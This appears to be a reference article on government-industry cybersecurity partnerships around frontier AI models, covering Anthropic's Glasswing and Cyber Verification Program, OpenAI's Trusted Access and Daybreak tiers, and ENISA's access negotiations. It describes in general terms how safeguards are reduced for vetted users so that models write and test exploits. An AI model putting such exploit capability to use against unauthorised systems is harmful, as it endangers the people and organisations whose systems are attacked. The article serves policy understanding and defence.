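# International cybersecurity partnerships on frontier AI models

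## The agencies, the companies and what they need from each other

In international cybersecurity partnerships on frontier AI models, public authorities work with the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two sides test the models, use them to defend computer networks and tell each other about attacks and software flaws. The companies, known as providers, are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All are American or American-owned, so every government except that of the United States deals with companies that answer to another state.

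Some of these arrangements predate 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, made them urgent. The model could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. White, in *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*, reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met banks to discuss what attackers might do with it. One company told ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, that it had about 80 catalogued flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. The number then rose to about 500 a day when the company began using frontier AI tools.

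### Three meanings of defence

"Frontier-model defence" can mean using the models to find and fix flaws, defending against attackers who use them, or protecting the models themselves from theft and copying. An arrangement that helps with one may not help with the others.

Anthropic set up Glasswing to find and fix flaws, and governments do the same with their own systems. Paul Chichester, director of operations at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in June 2026 that models inside the UK government were finding flaws that would once have taken "weeks or months", as Witts reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (2026). The NCSC is more cautious in its written guidance. It says that an organisation benefits only if it can check the findings, rank them and repair the causes, and that sending source code to an outside AI company carries its own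 risks, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*.

Defending against attackers who use models mostly means patching quickly, exposing fewer systems and noticing intruders sooner, none of which requires access to a frontier model. It is unclear how much time defenders have, but estimates from two agencies both give a hospital little time to prepare. ENISA expected in July 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might match the leading ones within 9 to 12 months. The Australian Signals Directorate was more pessimistic. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes it as saying that the assumption that hostile actors lag by many months is "no longer safe". The directorate pointed to researchers who had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. That evidence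 is weaker than it sounds, because someone reproducing a discovery already knows that there is something to find.

The models themselves also need protection. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model. A competitor can also imitate a model by training another one on its answers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". It also set conditions on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property for the access that providers give the government. Sharing powerful models for defence makes them harder to protect, because each ministry or bank that receives one is another place where somebody can misuse it or harvest its answers.

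### Who sits on the public side

National cybersecurity agencies protect their countries' networks mostly by giving advice. The British government told Parliament that the NCSC is the national technical authority for cyber security, including AI, but the NCSC cannot order a private company to patch anything. CISA, its American counterpart, has more power over government systems because it can issue Binding Operational Directives to civilian federal agencies. ENISA supports EU member states and institutions but has no power over providers.

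Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and often protect them too. In Britain, the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* authorises GCHQ to monitor or interfere with electronic emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to advise on cryptography and the protection of information. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so a provider that tells the NCSC about an unpatched flaw is telling an organisation that has a duty to help fix it but may also have a use for it.

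Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models but cannot block their release. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had tested over 30 models according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer of 28 April by Narayan (2026), a minister in the department that runs it. The American institute is part of NIST, the federal standards body. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the US government replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change described in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). NIST's page on the institute, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical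 weapons.

The European AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to investigate these providers, demand safety measures and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. ENISA notes that in extreme cases the Office can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. Financial supervisors such as the European Central Bank regulate banks and do not have these powers over models, but they also want to know what the models find.

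Several of these bodies in one country may deal with the same company, because no single body has all the powers, secrets and staff that the work requires. Under Trump's order, the Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, formed with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and volunteers from industry. The director of the NSA uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". CISA helps hospitals and utilities get defensive tools. CAISI's mandate makes it industry's primary point of contact in government for testing. These relations need not all be friendly at the same time. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of AI. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that the department was using Mythos to patch government software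 while hurrying to stop depending on the company.

### The life of a vulnerability

Much of the communication between these bodies and the providers concerns individual software flaws. An invented example shows how such a flaw is discovered and how long it takes to disappear. Two volunteers maintain a free software library that opens medical images. A manufacturer has built the library into a viewing program used by several hundred hospitals. Each image file begins with a number stating the size of the picture. The library reserves enough memory for that size, then copies in all the data the file contains. If the stated size is too small, the library writes past the end of the reserved memory, over whatever the computer keeps next to it. This mistake is a vulnerability, and because the volunteers do not know about it, it is also a zero-day.

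A model reading the code might notice the mismatch in minutes, but its output is only a candidate until a person reproduces the fault. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed total includes flaws that had already been reported and some that maintainers will probably choose not to fix. Anthropic names human review as the limiting step, and false alarms are plainly too few to be holding up the work.

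An attacker who found the same flaw would write an exploit, in this case an image file whose surplus data contains instructions that the computer then runs. Writing an exploit used to take skill and labour, which gave defenders time to respond. ENISA, citing the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, now considers that a flaw can be turned into a working exploit at machine speed.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's volunteer maintainers privately and withholds the details while they prepare a fix. The companies differ over how long to withhold them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or as soon as a patch is out. Those limits apply to reports from 1 January 2027; until then the deadline is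 90 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable, but it reserves the company's right to inform CISA and similar bodies abroad without the maintainer's consent, so an agency may learn of a flaw early if OpenAI chooses to tell it.

The volunteers now write a patch, here a line that compares the two sizes before copying. A model can draft that line, and Anthropic includes a proposed fix where it can. Somebody must still read the report, test the change and check that it does not create a new vulnerability, and the volunteers may have dozens of other reports waiting. According to ENISA, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their disclosure programme in January 2026 because they could not keep up with the volume and the noise. Reports have improved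 since then, so maintainers have more real flaws to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, about one in eight. Some of the reports were only days old, so this share understates what maintainers will eventually fix.

Once a patch is released, attackers can try to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, and AI models speed up this analysis. ENISA cites industry research in which attackers exploited new vulnerabilities within 15 minutes of disclosure. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for 30 days after a patch, but attackers can already learn a good deal from the patch itself.

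Meanwhile the manufacturer has to put the corrected library into its viewing program, and each hospital has to test the update against its scanners, get it approved and find an hour when radiology can do without its screens. Each hospital remains vulnerable until it has done this. ENISA describes an "authority gap" between the minutes an automated attack needs and the time a committee takes to approve a change. Automatic patching would narrow the gap but risk breaking something a patient depends on. Hospitals running a version that the manufacturer no longer supports will get no patch.

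On 1 May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", with many such cases at once, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" of technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old software.

### What each side wants

Agencies want early access to new models, and Trump's order provides for a voluntary framework in which providers give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Agencies also want to know how attackers' methods are changing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Federal Government Should Partner with Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026), a think-tank proposal, calls for a steady supply of intelligence from the companies on AI-enabled attack techniques, and for $500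 million of public money to help pay for AI-assisted defence.

Access to the models matters as much for other organisations as it does for the agencies. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Organisations that ENISA consulted worried that small European firms would not get the latest models.

Testers need technical detail that ordinary customers never see. In May 2026 CAISI made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model only refuses requests, testers learn how well its safeguards work but little about what it could do without them. Financial regulators pressed for Glasswing's findings to be shared beyond its partners, The Next Web reports.

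The providers' motives are harder to document because companies seldom publish them. The clearest is access to government testing expertise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when the institute was founded, argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. The government had an interest in making this argument, but the companies behave as if they accept it. According to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, Microsoft will build shared datasets and testing workflows with US government scientists, and has signed a similar agreement with AISI. Threat intelligence is a likely second motive. A provider sees what attackers type into its service, but an intelligence agency may know who they are and what else they are doing.

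A public body's involvement also gives companies legitimacy and something close to permission to release their models. American law requires no such permission, and Trump's order states that it does not authorise a licensing scheme. Yet the White House has drawn up a process for vetting frontier models before release, and in August it decided to share the details only with participating companies (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Participation is voluntary, but companies that take part at least learn of objections before launch. In the EU, the AI Office's powers make the incentive clearer.

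The partnerships also have a commercial side. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) provides for the company to give AISI priority technical access to its models and to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. It adds that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for public contracts.

### Legal forms, from talks to treaties

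Two arrangements may involve the same access and information but differ in what happens when one side stops cooperating. The loosest arrangements consist of conversation, or of a promise that the company alone controls. For example, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported that President Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026 to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

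| Form | Example | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Informal talks | EU officials and Anthropic discussing Mythos, April 2026 | None |
| Pledge or company policy | The executives' framework; OpenAI's disclosure policy | Normally none; the company can change it |
| Terms of use | Conditions that a user accepts to get a restricted model | A contract between provider and user, largely on the provider's terms |
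| Memorandum of understanding | Britain and Google DeepMind | Normally a political commitment only |
| Negotiated contract | A ministry buying a model service | Either party can enforce it in court |
| Executive order | Trump's order of 2 June 2026 | Binds federal agencies; this one places no duty on providers |
| Statute or EU regulation | The AI Act | Binds everyone within its scope, with penalties |
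| Treaty | A convention between states | Binds states; usually reaches companies through national law |

Memoranda are the most common form of published agreement, and their wording deliberately avoids firm commitments. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding". Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. The Australian Government (2026) signed a statement of intent with Anthropic that provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and is not meant to have legal effect.

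In a document between states, the choice of verb helps show whether it is meant to be a treaty. *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, guidance from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), reserves "agree" and "shall" for treaties. In a memorandum, "participants" instead state what they "will" do. Usage varies elsewhere. According to a Council of Europe presentation on non-binding instruments, some states also use the title "memorandum of understanding" for binding texts, and NIST calls CAISI's arrangements with companies "agreements" although they are voluntary. A document between a state and a company is not a treaty whatever verbs it uses, so the legal question is whether a national court would treat it as a contract. The British and Australian texts each contain a sentence intended to rule that out.

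## How Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders access to their models

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both give vetted defenders models that the general public cannot use, or public models with fewer safeguards, an approach called structured access. In April 2026, Anthropic picked about 50 organisations, while OpenAI invited anyone who could prove their identity and show that they did security work. By December, Anthropic was taking applications from individuals too, and both companies kept their most dangerous capabilities for a smaller group of organisations.

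### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April with eleven partners and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the eleven partners, which are all American and include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic charged partners $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens to use Claude Mythos Preview, but set aside up to $100 million in credits to cover their use.

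Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a second group of partners on 2 June, estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours companies whose code runs inside other people's systems, so the maker of a regional hospital's software might qualify but the hospital itself would not.

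Partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model, but the June announcement does not list them. The closest published list is for the top tier of a later programme, into which Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members. It includes phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices with malware protection, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Applicants attest that they have these controls.

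Partners may use the model only for defence. They use it to scan their own code, write patches and check new software before release. They can also run simulated attacks on their own systems and have the model rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's email.

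At first, partners could not tell outsiders what they had found, so they could not warn others who ran the same vulnerable software. Partners had asked for this confidentiality, according to Quartz (2026), because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets once attackers knew they were members. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others", as Gizmodo reported. On 18 May, Anthropic announced that partners could inform regulators, other companies' security teams, open-source maintainers and the media, and could share tools and code, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*. They must still follow responsible disclosure norms.

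### Who joined in June

Anthropic said the second group had about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and brought in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name any of the organisations. Public information about the membership comes from the press and from members themselves.

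The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, gave the most detailed list of the new partners' countries. According to Capital Brief's account of that list, the partners came from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and eleven other countries in Europe and Asia. Anthropic spoke only of organisations based in those countries, so a country's inclusion does not mean that its government has access to the model.

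The Financial Times also named NATO and ENISA. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* later listed NATO, Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency, KISA, among the organisations that had confirmed their own entry, but it quoted no statement from NATO. NATO's access is therefore likely but poorly documented. ENISA's access is better documented because the European Commission confirmed it, though Techzine reported that the agency began testing a Mythos model only after months of negotiation. According to *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026), the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to announce its membership publicly.

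### Why patching became the bottleneck

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of these flaws. The figures come from Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic is withholding most details until users have had time to install patches, and it did not say whether humans had confirmed all 10,000 flaws.

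Anthropic did publish a check of the model's ratings for a separate set of findings, from its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws in that scan as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. If the partners' total includes unchecked ratings, the number of serious flaws may be well below 10,000.

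Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious open-source flaws by that date, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Before sending a report, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes up the details. Maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Others preferred to see findings at once, and Anthropic sent 1,129 reports without review.

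In June, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote of the reported flaws that "almost none of them has been patched," and he objected to Anthropic's asking the public to trust figures whose details it would not release (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had explained the low number by saying that most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers normally get and that some patches appear without an announcement. It also conceded that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Maintainers had patched one in seven of the serious flaws in May, and the November share was about one in eight, which supports that concession. The two shares are only roughly comparable, but there is no sign of maintainers catching up.

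Companies fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do, since they don't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Giving more organisations a good model to use on their own code may therefore reduce risk sooner than sending more reports to open-source maintainers.

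### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its programme as a pilot on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code can come from the code's owner or from an attacker. A safeguard based only on the request will block legitimate work, so OpenAI also considers who is asking.

On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer requests and to analyse compiled programs whose source code is unavailable. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that users had to submit a further application for this model, and doubted that OpenAI's approach differed much from Anthropic's.

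An individual applicant now needs a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in, and must then pass an identity check. In April, the check required submitting a photo of a government ID to the verification company Persona. A business applies once, through an administrator, and may have to describe its security team and planned work. Governments apply separately. OpenAI warns that none of these steps guarantees approval.

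A demonstration in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changes what the models will do. GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards refuses to write a working exploit for a published flaw. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and tests it on a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server. It still refuses to attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead. The request does not prove that the user has permission to attack the site, so at this level OpenAI relies on having vetted the user and on monitoring what they do.

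In August OpenAI renamed the levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Red is for authorised attacks, including penetration testing and exploit development. At both levels, users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques at different access levels. These techniques included bypassing a login and gaining an administrator's powers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red, completed 95%. One example was a tool that gets past a Mac's password store to decrypt browser cookies, which a penetration tester may need but a thief could also use. OpenAI acknowledged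 that reducing safeguards adds risks from misuse and from the models' own misbehaviour.

By the end of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for which users needed Red. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber required another approval in addition to Red.

Smaller organisations can also benefit without joining. Under a partner programme that began in June, security firms including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike use the models on behalf of customers, who get no direct access, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure.

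### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

By 22 May Anthropic had also begun its own application-based scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. It at first offered a single level of access, which let security professionals use Anthropic's public models without some of the usual safeguards. In October Anthropic split the program into three tiers and added its Mythos models to all of them, so it now looks a lot like Daybreak.

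| | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access: individuals and organisations | Blue: individuals and organisations |
| Authorised attacks | Red Team Access: organisations, up to 75 users | Red: organisations |
| Most restricted | Specialized Access: organisations, up to 25 users, for testing systems such as power grids | GPT-6 Cyber: Red organisations with a further approval |
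| Who reviews the most restricted level | Anthropic with the US government | OpenAI |

Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government ID, describe their work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. As of 2 December, the tier included Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription could therefore apply for a Mythos model eight months after Anthropic had restricted the first one to about 50 organisations.

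Applicants for Red Team Access must provide more evidence. A testing firm can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's internal team must document its security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Reviews should take two weeks but were taking longer because of high demand. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference and physical damage. By default, members must also let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, which a ministry with sensitive code may find hard to accept.

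### What governments do in the two programmes

Governments use both programmes. The NSA had Mythos Preview by late April, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, and government teams can apply to either company. Governments also test the models. OpenAI reported that it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and Britain's AISI. AISI also tested Mythos Preview. Both companies say they discussed their plans with American officials.

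The US government has done more than advise Anthropic. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that in late April the White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. Officials had security concerns and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Five weeks later Anthropic admitted about 150, after what it described as close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement what had changed.

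The US government now helps review every new application for Specialized Access, the top tier, including applications from abroad. Existing Glasswing members need no new approval for current models. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also explains why Anthropic may refuse an applicant at any tier. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

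### The dispute over company-chosen access

Critics object that Glasswing let a private American company decide which countries could defend themselves first. CPO Magazine described weeks of European concern about being left behind while selected American and British organisations had the model. Anthropic's choice of partners partly addresses this objection, because a patch for a widely used browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it, in any country. Those patches don't protect software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, and the people who run that software had to wait for access to the model.

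Anthropic defends the restriction mainly by arguing that releasing the model widely would have helped attackers. In May it said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison agreed that the restriction was needed. The patching figures strengthen the case, since maintainers had not yet fixed 455 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, and an attacker with the same model could have found many of those still unfixed.

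This is a good argument against general release, but the allies who complained were asking only for their own access. Giving the model to a national cybersecurity agency in Paris or Berlin would have added some risk of theft or misuse, but far less than releasing it to everyone. Delay also left organisations less time to prepare. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so each month of waiting used up a good part of that time.

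OpenAI sided with the critics in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), which rejected deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria. Those criteria made access easier to get, but OpenAI still decides who gets its cyber models. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. About a week later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Either Anthropic finished the safeguards very quickly or it had lowered its standard.

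By July, the allies' complaints were increasingly about the US government, which had suspended access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, in June. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* described European governments as frustrated that the United States decided which allies could use the strongest models. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that such tools improve defenders' chances only if access stays reliable and uninterrupted. Anthropic cannot guarantee such access to the partners it chooses.

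## How ENISA got access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

By 10 September 2026, ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI had released Astra a week earlier. Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model on 7 April, and European politicians and bank supervisors complained for much of the spring that Europe could not use it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, did most of the negotiating for ENISA.

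| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | | Announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| 6 May | | Stays away from a hearing in the European Parliament |
| 11 May | Offers the EU GPT-5.5-Cyber | Has met the Commission four or five times without discussing access |
| 29 May | | Meets Commission officials in San Francisco |
| 30–31 May | | Tells the Commission that it will let ENISA into Project Glasswing |
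| 12–30 June | | Must keep Mythos 5 from foreign nationals under a US order |
| Before September's release | Gives ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber (date unpublished) | |
| 3 September | Releases GPT-6 Astra | |
| 10 September | Commission confirms that ENISA has Astra | Commission confirms that ENISA has Mythos 5 |

### What European agencies had in April

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's BSI, said four days after Anthropic's announcement that her agency was in contact with the company. The BSI had not been able to test Mythos, but its staff had learned something about how it worked by talking to the developers, according to dpa's *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Plattner expected upheaval in how organisations handle software flaws, and thought this raised questions of European security and sovereignty.

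Politico surveyed eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only the BSI reported contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Britain's AISI already had the model and had published results, so Anthropic was willing to share it with at least one foreign government.

Talks were a poor substitute for access to the model, because the developers could describe the kinds of flaw that Mythos found but could not tell the BSI which flaws it would find in German systems. Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made the same complaint on behalf of banks on 29 April. Canepa reports in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* that he wanted the Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic, "or rather the United States". Theurer evidently thought that Washington had a say, and he had some reason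 to, since the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to give more companies access at about that time.

### OpenAI's offer

On 11 May OpenAI offered the EU access to its new model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as part of what it called the OpenAI EU Cyber Action Plan. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, had written to the Commission. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that OpenAI had also begun contacting member states, and that Osborne spoke of defending Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure.

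Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* that OpenAI's offer covered businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies. They would get the model through a limited preview for vetted security teams. Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* that OpenAI planned to give the AI Office GPT-5.5-Cyber and the ordinary GPT-5.5. The plan therefore looks more like a way for Europeans to join OpenAI's existing Trusted Access programme than a separate agreement with the EU.

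OpenAI may also have wanted better relations with the EU. The business magazine Raconteur pointed out that the EU was then considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category with extra legal duties. This motive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it prompted the offer.

GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI offered, was about as capable as Mythos, which Europe lacked. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos passed 68.6%. Raconteur concluded that European institutions could now protect themselves as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. Two models with similar scores can still find different flaws in the same code, so a defender would rather have both. But the scores suggest that Europe's disadvantage after 11 May was smaller than the complaints about Mythos implied, at least for organisations that could get GPT-5.5. Deutsche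 Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European companies already had it.

It is unclear when ENISA first used an OpenAI model, or whether it ever used GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had offered in May. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, says the company had worked with "EU and national cyber agencies" since early May, but does not name them. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got Astra.

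### Pressure on Anthropic

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered it, Tolomia reported.

The European Parliament's internal market committee had already invited Anthropic to a public hearing on 6 May. ENISA officials attended, but Anthropic declined, saying the invitation had come at short notice. That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

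The officials who attended the hearing were calmer than the letter-writers. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, confirmed that her staff had talked to Anthropic but had not received the model, and said that other models would soon have similar abilities. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch their own software successfully. He expected a painful few years but no "doomsday". Despina Spanou, a Commission official, wanted governments to attend to basic security as well, and said that "very few" member states had not yet written NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, into national law. LaCasse cites an industry count in which 21 of the 27 member states had done so and six had not.

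Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank made a similar point to banks, saying that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Raconteur reported. He thought that being without Mythos made their position worse, so they should prepare faster.

Regnier also said, in something close to a threat, that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed.

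### The offer that became "access" in the press

At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available to the EU, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that it would let ENISA join Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported this on 1 June, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter.

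Bloomberg had described a plan, but others soon wrote as if ENISA already had Mythos. Techzine reported that ENISA was now authorised to use it. On 17 June, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, listed ENISA among the organisations with which Anthropic had shared the model.

These reports were wrong. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access, although the article's subheading stated that EU authorities had gained it. Another ENISA source said that access had "not yet been confirmed", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The Commission welcomed only "potential future access", Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

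The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. Neither side published what this would involve, but Anthropic's later conditions for its most restricted tier suggest what the company may have wanted.

A US government order on 12 June barred everyone who was not a US national, including cyber defenders in partner countries, from accessing Anthropic's two newest models, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA was due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco six days later, at the company's invitation. The Commission said the two had arranged the meeting before the order, according to Landauro's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says* (2026). The Commission did not explain how Anthropic could keep its offer while obeying the order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity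 agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

Meanwhile, ENISA was writing its guidance on frontier AI. It finished the first internal draft on 4 May, before either company's offer became public, and made its last edits on 18 and 19 June, when it still had no access to Mythos. It relied instead on outside research and on what national authorities, companies and open-source developers told it. Some of them said that organisations in the EU needed access to AI models and needed to develop their own.

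### What ENISA received in September

The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic declined to comment.

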